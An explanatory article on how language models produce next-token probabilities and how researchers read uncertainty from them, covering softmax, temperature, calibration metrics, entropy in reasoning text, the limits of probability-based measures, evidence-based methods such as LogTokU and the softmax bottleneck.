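# Reading a language model's uncertainty from its probabilities: softmax, entropy, improbability and what sampling discards

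## How a language model produces probabilities and turns them into text

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that are large neural networks, with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that were fitted to very large collections of text during training. To answer a question, the network computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The chatbot then adds one of those words or fragments to the end of the text and repeats the process. The reader sees the chosen words but not the probabilities.

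That loss matters because language models produce false answers as fluently as true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to reply only if it knew the date. The replies were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement among the replies suggests guesswork, which a reader could not detect from any one of them. Researchers who work on uncertainty quantification look for signs of guesswork in the model's probabilities and try to turn them into a numerical score for how far a user should trust an answer.

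### One step of generation

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Before the network runs, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. A common way to build a tokenizer is byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text, so that common words end up as one token and rare words as several. OpenAI's published tokenizer for its gpt-oss models works this way and has 201,088 tokens. The cuts can look odd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model receiving the word "DEEPSEEK" as D/EEP/SEE/K.

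From the tokens so far, the network computes one raw score, a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and n is the size of the vocabulary. Exponentiation makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add to one, which gives the next-token distribution. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is e (about 2.7) times as probable. No token with a finite logit gets a probability of exactly zero, even if it would be an absurd continuation.

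Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens, and their logits after "The capital of Scotland is" are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 31.19. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities in the third column below.

| Token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 3 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
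| Glasgow | 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Aberdeen | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Perth | 0 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

Temperature divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 6, 4, 2 and 0, so the gaps double and the distribution sharpens. At 2, the gaps halve and the distribution flattens. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, but it changes their probabilities a good deal, so a probability such as 0.87 means little as a sign of confidence unless the temperature is known. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) treats a change of temperature as, in effect, a change of model. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged, and training normally fits this unmodified distribution.

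A rule outside the network then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "Edinburgh". Sampling draws a token at random according to the distribution, so at temperature 1 it picks "Edinburgh" in about 64 runs out of 100 and "Glasgow" in about 24. As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Software usually decodes greedily when the temperature is set to zero, because it cannot divide by zero. Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens before sampling.

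The chosen token joins the text, the network computes a new distribution that takes it into account, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Herbold and Lemmerich picture the whole process as a tree. Its root is the empty text, each branch adds a token, and each branch carries the probability of that token given everything before it. One answer is one path through the tree. Its probability follows from the chain rule, which for a prompt x and an answer of tokens y₁ to yₘ reads:

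p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

If "Edinburgh" has probability 0.64, a full stop after it 0.50 and the end marker after that 0.90 (again, invented numbers), the complete answer has probability 0.64 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.288. Programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because the product for a long text becomes too small for a computer to store.

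The chain rule also implies that greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose one candidate for the first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while a second candidate has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first candidate and produces a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, although the second candidate leads to a text with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

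Developers who use a model over the internet used to choose the temperature themselves, but some no longer can. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results in mathematics and reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, setting a custom temperature has no effect on that later model, and Google's guide to recent models lists the setting as deprecated. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that the setting has no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 either. Users of models where the setting has no effect can still ask the same question many times, but they cannot use temperature to sharpen the distribution or switch to greedy decoding.

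### What training does to the probabilities

Training connects a model's probabilities to something outside the network. Softmax alone ensures only that they are positive and add to one, which is true even when the network's parameters are random.

In pretraining, the network computes a next-token distribution at every position of a real text, and the training program compares it with the actual next token. The program measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, averaged over all positions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss for the next word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to "chocolate". A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, a quarter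 gives 2 bits, and one in a hundred gives about 6.6 bits. Raschka uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning; dividing a loss in those units by 0.693 converts it to bits.

The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. This pushes the actual token's logit up in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's own probability. If the text in the Scottish example had continued with "Glasgow", the upward push would be 0.76, and the downward pushes would be 0.64 on "Edinburgh", 0.09 on "Aberdeen" and 0.03 on "Perth". The formula for the loss includes only the actual token's probability. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the other tokens lose probability only because the softmax keeps the total at one.

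Over many examples, the training updates balance where each token's probability in a context equals its frequency there. Suppose "tea" follows a certain context 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. The loss rises to 1.00 bits if the model gives "tea" 0.5, and to 1.10 bits if it gives "tea" 0.9. If it gives "tea" a probability of 1, the loss is infinite, because "coffee" sometimes follows. Training therefore favors probabilities that match the variation in the text, which is the basic reason to expect them to contain information about uncertainty.

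But long contexts almost never occur twice, so the network cannot count what follows each one, and the argument has to work for groups of contexts instead. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is right only 60% of the time on the questions where its confidence is 70%. A crude correction, lowering the confidence to 60% whenever it is 70%, would reduce the loss slightly, from 1.004 to 0.971 bits for a one-token yes-or-no answer. They prove that a model's confidence matches its accuracy perfectly if and only if no correction of this kind can reduce the loss.

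Kalai and colleagues reach a similar result with a derivative. They multiply every output probability above a certain threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is the same size as the gap between the probability the model gives to those outputs and their share of the training distribution. If there is a gap, a small change in s would lower the loss. Both arguments therefore rely on the assumption that training finds such easy improvements. Nakkiran and colleagues have only partial proofs of this, though it is a much weaker assumption than that training finds the best possible model.

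If all this holds, the probabilities approach the frequency of words in text. They reflect the truth only as far as the text is true, so a misconception that most documents repeat will get a high probability. A model whose probabilities match these frequencies well can still produce false output. If Kalai's birthday were missing from the training data and the model spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, its confidence in each date would be exactly right, but sampling would still produce a wrong date 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts like this one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, we should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

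A base model has been trained only to predict text in this way. A post-trained model has been trained further to follow instructions or earn rewards, often with a different loss, and the argument above does not apply to that loss.

Cross-entropy loss is also used to measure progress, usually as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers and published figures from OpenAI, where he is chief scientist. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Newer base models thus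 put more probability on the code that programmers actually wrote. Separate tests are needed to find out whether predictions to which such a model gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and frequency. The classic example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, is a weather forecaster whose 30% forecasts are followed by rain 30% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. For a language model, the simplest case is a multiple-choice question, where one token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer and its probability is the confidence. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) also describes a version for the whole distribution. A model is calibrated in this sense if its entropy, which is the loss expected if its probabilities were correct, equals its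 actual loss.

The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Here are 200 invented answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
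| below 0.5 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| above 0.9 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |

The ECE is (20 × 0.05 + 30 × 0 + 50 × 0.06 + 100 × 0.09) / 200 = 0.065. Its value depends on the choice of bins. With all 200 answers in a single bin, the underconfidence in the first row would cancel part of the overconfidence in later rows, giving an ECE of 0.055. Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed variant in their measurements.

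The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24, while 0.9 has 0.33. Because exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score, the rule can be used to train models as well as test them. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts it to train models to write out a confidence, and proves that the adapted score is best when the model puts all its probability on the confidence figure nearest to the true chance.

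Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Because only the ranking matters, the AUROC works for any uncertainty score, including one measured in bits, which can't be read as a percentage.

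A confidence score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and it can also separate them while being poorly calibrated. Suppose seven of ten answers are right. One method gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to check. Another method gives the seven right answers 0.99 and the three wrong ones 0.90. Its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is 0.963 against an accuracy of 0.7, and with both values in one bin the ECE is 0.263. The Brier score, which reflects both qualities, is slightly better for the first method (0.21 against 0.243, where lower is better). The second method is still more useful, because someone with a sample of checked answers could learn that 0.90 signals a likely error, whereas adjusting a constant score can't show which three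 answers are wrong.

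## Entropy at a single step: what it measures and what it misses

A next-token distribution can contain hundreds of thousands of probabilities. To compare the uncertainty at different steps, researchers usually condense them into one number, the entropy. Entropy builds on surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, which is the same quantity as the training loss on a single token. Entropy is the average surprisal of all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities:

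H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

In the invented example of the Scottish capital, the logits 3, 2, 1 and 0 gave "Edinburgh", "Glasgow", "Aberdeen" and "Perth" probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Their surprisals are 0.64, 2.08, 3.52 and 4.96 bits. Multiplying each surprisal by its probability (before rounding) gives 0.41, 0.49, 0.31 and 0.16, which add up to an entropy of 1.37 bits. "Glasgow" contributes more to the entropy than "Edinburgh" although it is much less probable, because its surprisal is more than three times as high.

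Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally probable. The maximum for n tokens is log₂ n bits, which is 2 bits for four tokens and 17.6 bits for the 201,088 tokens of the gpt-oss vocabulary. The same four logits give an entropy of 0.66 bits at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.80 bits at a temperature of 2, so entropies are comparable only at the same temperature.

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same uncertainty. For 1.37 bits, that number is 2.6. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it the effective branching factor in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*. They use natural logarithms and raise e to the power of the entropy, which gives the same result.

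### Other ways to summarise the distribution

Several related measures are simpler or more specialised than entropy. The simplest is the top probability, also called *maximum softmax probability*. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of uncertainty methods, lists it among the most common baselines. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, or sometimes between the two highest logits. Top-k entropy uses only the k most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add to one. Varentropy is the variance of the surprisal, so it measures how much the surprisals of the possible tokens differ from their average. The table compares these measures for four invented distributions.

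| Distribution | Top probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) | Top-20 entropy (bits) | Varentropy (bits²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens at 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 tokens at 1/4 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 token at 1/2, 4 at 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 token at 1/2, 512 at 1/1024 | 0.50 | 0.499 | 5.5 | 0.37 | 20.25 |

The top probability is the chance that sampling picks the most probable token, but it is the same in three of these four rows. The margin shows how close the top two tokens are in probability but ignores all the others. Varentropy distinguishes an even distribution from one with a favourite and many improbable alternatives, as the two distributions with 2 bits of entropy show. It is zero both when the distribution is even and when one token is certain, so it is useful only alongside the entropy.

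Top-k entropy is used mostly because of limits in what software returns. Many services return log-probabilities for no more than 20 tokens per step. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) computes entropy from the top 20 for this reason, even though its models are open. The loss is usually small, but in the last row of the table the top 20 tokens contain only 52% of the probability, and the measured entropy falls from 5.5 bits to 0.37. Putting all the missing probability into a single "other" category gives 1.19 bits, which is still far too low.

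None of this guarantees that a measure finds errors. *UT-ACA* (2026) tested the logit margin, the gap between the top two logits, as a detector of unreliable tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its accuracy was 55.5%, and it caught only 48% of the tokens that a larger model had labelled as unknown or hallucinated. A detector trained on logits and internal activations reached 83.4% accuracy, so the margin evidently lacked much of the information about reliability in that test.

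### Where entropy is high in reasoning text

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy in such text. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, and collected more than a million tokens at temperature 1. About half of the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model had almost no uncertainty when choosing them. Only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is 0.97 bits if the logarithm is natural.

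The tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that connect or redirect the argument, such as "wait", "however", "since", "thus" and "suppose". Word endings, pieces of program code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest average entropy. Wang and colleagues describe the high-entropy tokens as forks, where the reasoning can continue in several directions.

They tested this interpretation by setting separate temperatures for steps above and below the 0.672 threshold. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy steps hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at high-entropy steps gave much better results than raising it at the others, where the output could turn into nonsense. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, updating on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as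 it did with updates on all tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the 2025 AIME problems. Training on the other 80% made results much worse. These experiments show that high-entropy steps matter as a group. Finding out whether a particular token changes the final answer requires restarting the text from that token.

Measurements from 2026 show a similar pattern in other models, with some complications. Jiang and colleagues looked for high-entropy stretches of text rather than isolated tokens. They took the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 500 mathematics problems, marked the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each text, and kept a stretch only if most tokens in a five-token window were marked. The most common words in these stretches included "maybe", "perhaps", "seems", "wait", "check" and "hold".

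They then used high-entropy tokens to divide each chain of thought into segments, and had the model answer without the final ones. Dropping the last segment saved 26.8% of the reasoning tokens and reduced accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Dropping the last four saved 67.4% and reduced accuracy by 8.6 points. Many of the late high-entropy stretches were therefore rechecks of an answer the model could already have given, and it would often have been wrong to take them as signs of a doubtful answer.

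This uneven distribution also affects averages. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. A few transition words account for most of it, so the average entropy of a chain of thought roughly reflects how often it uses those words. Frequent use of "wait" would raise the average, whatever the difficulty of the problem.

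High entropy also occurs at tokens that have little to do with planning. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports it for fragments of formulas, such as "frac", "sqrt" and "theta", and for words like "maybe". This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who list parts of mathematical expressions among the most predictable tokens. Both can be right, since the symbol that opens a formula may be hard to predict while the rest follows from it. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* also gives an example where the model wrote "x-2=e" and the wrong token, "e", had high entropy.

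The change in entropy over a text may be more informative than its level. *ERR+* (2026) tracked the running average of entropy in correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. After an early exploratory phase, the average fell more sharply in the correct solutions. On one AIME problem, it stayed high throughout an incorrect attempt but showed a long decline in a correct attempt by the same model. The pooled data show a difference between groups but don't establish how well the decline identifies a single wrong solution.

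The strongest evidence against the idea that entropy shows which parts of the reasoning matter comes from *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection*. Across six models from three families, neither deleting low-entropy sentences from the chain of thought nor deleting high-entropy ones did significantly better than deleting sentences at random. Earlier studies had reported little or no loss of accuracy from one strategy or the other, but most had not compared it with random deletion. When at least half of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was deleted, random deletion preserved 78 to 90% of the original performance on the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 40 to 79% when the low-entropy sentences were kept and 60 to 89% when the high-entropy ones were kept.

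Keeping individual low-entropy tokens did help in mathematics, but the paper attributes the advantage to digits, and it disappeared once the researchers excluded numbers. Digits have low entropy because there are few options where a number is expected, and in mathematics they contain much of the content. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, but the importance of that token depends on the task.

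### One bit with different causes

Entropy, top probability, margin and varentropy depend only on the tokens' probabilities, not on their meanings, so they can't distinguish between different reasons for uncertainty. If a model gives each of two tokens a probability of one half, the entropy is 1 bit whatever the tokens are. After "The fair coin landed on", they could be "heads" and "tails", and the uncertainty is due to chance. After a question about who wrote *Hamlet*, they could be "William" and "Shakespeare", which begin two wordings of the same answer. After "The capital of Australia is", they could be "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the model lacks the knowledge to choose the correct answer.

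Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, as with the coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as with the Australian capital, and more data can in principle reduce it, but not aleatoric uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the division is a modelling convention. The same variation can count as either kind, depending on the kind of model and the information it receives. A coin toss is random for a model that reads only a sentence about it, but it might be largely predictable for one with exact measurements of the throw.

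This division fits language poorly. Some people write "William" and others write "Shakespeare", so no amount of training text would settle the choice, but the choice doesn't affect whether the answer is true. A vague question also causes uncertainty that more training data would not remove, although the person who asked could remove it by adding a sentence.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such differences matter, using 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has a single correct answer, so uncertainty about it should come from gaps in the model's knowledge. The second has more than one correct answer, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential context, so the right response is to ask for clarification. GPT-5 rewrote the questions from an existing dataset,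 and people checked and corrected them.

The researchers tested five models with a score called the prediction rejection ratio. It measures how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as answers are discarded in order of uncertainty. A score of 1 means the ordering is ideal, and 0 means it is no better than random. Mean token entropy, the average entropy over an answer's tokens, scored 0.593 on questions with a single answer, 0.405 on questions with several valid answers, and 0.445 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions. With all three kinds together, as in ordinary use, it scored 0.401.

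Entropy helped to find wrong answers in every setting, but it lost a third of its usefulness when a question had several good answers. This is because a model that can name twenty desert animals, for example, has to divide its probability among them. All the other methods in the study also became less useful, including those that draw several answers and group them by meaning. Grouping keeps two wordings of one answer, such as "William" and "Shakespeare", from counting as disagreement, but "camel" and "scorpion" still count.

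### What the probabilities refer to

The examples so far assume that a probability of one half for "heads" describes the coin. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that researchers often make this assumption without justification. They distinguish three distributions that a user might want from a model.

- The completion distribution describes how often a text continues in a certain way.
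- The response distribution describes what a system should output when someone gives it a question or an instruction.
- The event distribution describes how probable the outcomes are in the world.

If a biased coin lands on heads 60% of the time, the event distribution gives heads 0.6. The completion distribution may give it more, because writers mention heads more often than tails. If someone asks for a prediction, the best response is always "heads", which is right 60% of the time. A system that answered "heads" in 60% of its replies and "tails" in 40% would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. An ideal response distribution therefore has zero entropy, even though the outcome is far from certain.

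The completion and event distributions are the same if the text consists of faithful reports by people who saw the outcome, but ordinary text rarely does. Wagner and Abend cite research in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana. The same problem arises with opinions. If 10% of people say that the Earth is flat, a model that imitates the population would confidently say so in 10% of its replies, but the probability that the Earth is flat is not 10%.

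The appropriate distribution depends partly on the form of the prompt. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match its frequency in text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the best answer is always the most frequent word, so that word's probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend therefore see no defect in a model whose probabilities differ between the two prompts, although earlier researchers had treated such differences as evidence of one.

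Wagner and Abend argue that a model meant to be accurate should always output its best estimate of a birth date, even if that date has only a 55% chance of being right. They therefore conclude that generation probabilities should not be interpreted as confidence scores. Only a probability written out in the model's output, such as a percentage, has the event distribution as its target, and these written probabilities have their own biases. Wagner and Abend also object to an earlier lower bound on hallucination by Kalai and Vempala, which assumes that a text-generating model ought to be calibrated.

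The objection is weaker for base models, since their training loss rewards probabilities that match frequencies. For post-trained models, it explains why low entropy need not mean that the answer is certain. But it describes what an ideal model should do, and actual models are not ideal. The instruction-tuned models that Goloburda and colleagues tested tended to have higher entropy when they were wrong. If their probabilities contained no information about correctness, the score of 0.593 would have been close to zero.

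Games of chance allow a direct test because the event distribution is known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts such as "Flip a coin", "Roll a six-sided die" and "Pick a Shakespeare play". They repeated each prompt with explicit odds, using phrases such as "Flip a fair coin" or "uniformly at random". In every prompt, they asked for only the result so that other words would not affect the measurement. They drew five samples per prompt from each model and computed entropy from the 20 most probable tokens plus one "other" category.

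Every response was a valid outcome, but the probabilities were far from the true odds. The table shows averages for some of the prompts with the explicit instruction.

| Scenario | True probability of the result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek | True entropy (bits) | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| Die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 | 2.58 | 0.447 | 1.16 |
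| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.978 | 1.59 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 | 5.7 | 3.49 | 0.061 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.29 | 2.98 | 1.1 |

Both models answered "heads" in all ten coin tosses and "4" in all ten die rolls. Asking for randomness helped in some cases. With "uniformly at random" in the prompt, GPT-4.1's probability for its chosen play fell from 0.66 to 0.2, and the entropy rose from 0.89 to 2.98 bits. In other cases it had the opposite effect, and DeepSeek's probability for its chosen card rose from 0.6 to 0.994. Even so, both models could explain the correct odds in follow-up conversations.

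Five samples is a small number, and the entropies for large sets of outcomes are doubtful. With 20 tokens and one extra category, the entropy at one position cannot exceed log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits. The true entropy is higher than that in seven of the ten scenarios, so even a perfectly random model would have appeared to fail. This limit does not affect the coin, die, or rock-paper-scissors scenarios, which are enough to establish the main result. For the coin, an entropy of 0.008 bits meant that the model would almost certainly write "heads", not that the coin itself was predictable. A user who wanted a random choice would have got the same one almost every time.

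### Strength of evidence and the softmax

The softmax also discards information. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) points out that any measure that depends only on the probabilities, including entropy, therefore cannot detect such a shift. For two tokens, logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and an entropy of 0.53 bits, and so do logits of 30 and 28.

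Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*, argue that the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, matters. They imagine one model whose training data contains a question three times, answered once each with a, b and c, and another whose data contains it 3,000 times, with the same three answers in equal shares. Both models should give each answer a probability of one third. But the second has far more evidence that all three answers are acceptable, so Ma and colleagues expect its logits to be higher.

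Their real example comes from Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. When asked for the name of a US president, the model gave its most probable first token a probability of only 0.377, with an entropy of 2.03, although it had learned many correct names. When asked about the ultimate fate of the universe, an unsolved problem, it gave the top token a probability of 0.828, with an entropy of 0.68. By both measures, the model appeared more reliable on the unsolved problem than on the easy question.

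Ma and colleagues' method, LogTokU, treats the K highest logits as amounts of evidence α₁ to α_K. These become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. More evidence makes it narrower. The method computes two quantities from it, where α₀ is the sum of the evidence and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function:

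AU = −Σ (αₖ / α₀) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

EU = K / Σ (αₖ + 1)

AU, the expected entropy, stands for aleatoric uncertainty, and EU stands for epistemic uncertainty. Together they separate cases that look alike in the probabilities. High AU with low EU means the model has strong evidence for several tokens, as with the presidents. High AU with high EU means it has little evidence for any. Low AU with high EU means one token stands out but the evidence for it is weak.

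For the logits 20 and 18 with K = 2, EU is 2 / (21 + 19) = 0.050. For 30 and 28, it is 2 / (31 + 29) = 0.033, while AU hardly changes, from 0.98 to 0.99 bits. The method thus distinguishes two pairs of logits to which the softmax gives the same probabilities. However, AU is close to its maximum of 1 bit in both cases, although the entropy of the actual next-token distribution is only 0.53 bits. This is because the Dirichlet distribution weights the tokens in proportion to their logits, so 20 and 18 count as nearly equal evidence, whereas the softmax exponentiates the logits, which makes the first token more than seven times as probable as the second.

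EU also simplifies to 1/(m + 1), where m is the average of the top K logits, so it depends entirely on the level of the logits, which the training loss ignores. Ma and colleagues argue that training nevertheless constrains this level. They rewrite the loss so that one part resembles the loss of evidential models, which learn amounts of evidence directly, and another part penalises large logits. In their account, a logit grows only when training can raise the evidence for the correct token while keeping the evidence for competing tokens low.

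This argument is suggestive but incomplete. In each training update, the upward push on the correct token's logit equals the sum of the downward pushes on all the others (0.76 against 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.03 in the "Glasgow" example), so the loss never directly pushes the sum of the logits up or down. The top few logits can still rise together while thousands of others fall, and once those others have almost no probability, a further rise barely changes the softmax probabilities. The top logits could therefore reflect the amount of evidence, but whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

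Ma and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. To score an answer, they multiplied AU by EU for each token and averaged the products for the least reliable tokens. They judged whether each answer was correct using an automatic measure of its similarity to reference answers. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Model | Top probability | Entropy | LogTokU |
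|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.614 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.798 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.664 | 0.691 | 0.718 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.612 | 0.640 | 0.697 |

LogTokU did better than entropy for every model, by 2 to 8 points. It also did better in a second test, where a model labelled the emotion in a tweet and could add a second label if its uncertainty was low enough. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the normalised score was 74.9% using entropy and 86.2% using LogTokU. LogTokU was built for cases like the presidents and the tweets, where more than one token is acceptable.

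However, these results come from older models and a single question-answering benchmark. Semantic entropy scored between 0.49 and 0.63 on the same questions, close to guessing for some models, whereas in Goloburda and colleagues' study it did about as well as token entropy. TruthfulQA may be unusually hard for methods that measure disagreement among sampled answers, since a model can consistently repeat a popular misconception.

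*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) applies the same idea using the free energy, which at temperature 1 is −ln Σ exp(zⱼ). Adding 10 to every logit lowers this quantity by 10, so it preserves the logits' overall level without the Dirichlet construction. In the *UT-ACA* experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a trained classifier's Dirichlet measure of total evidence identified unreliable tokens with 58.3% accuracy, little better than the logit margin. A similar classifier's probability reached 70.9%. The Dirichlet measure in *UT-ACA* is constructed differently from LogTokU's, but the result suggests that the amount of evidence is a weak signal by itself.

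Services that return log-probabilities have already applied the softmax, so their users cannot recover the logits' overall level. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) works around this by training an accessible proxy model to reproduce the closed model's responses, then applying Ma and colleagues' approach to the proxy's logits. But those logits come from the proxy's own training, so they may not reflect how much evidence the closed model had.

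### Errors from the output layer

A model cannot produce some distributions because of the shape of its last layer. Before computing logits, the network condenses the context into a list of d numbers, the hidden state. The output layer holds another list of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the token's logit. In many models d is a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

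The softmax bottleneck is usually described using a table of log-probabilities, with one column for each context and one row for each token. The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, explain that the model's table has a rank of at most d + 1, where d is the size of the hidden state and the extra one comes from the softmax's normalisation. If the language's true table has a higher rank, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved this and named the problem.

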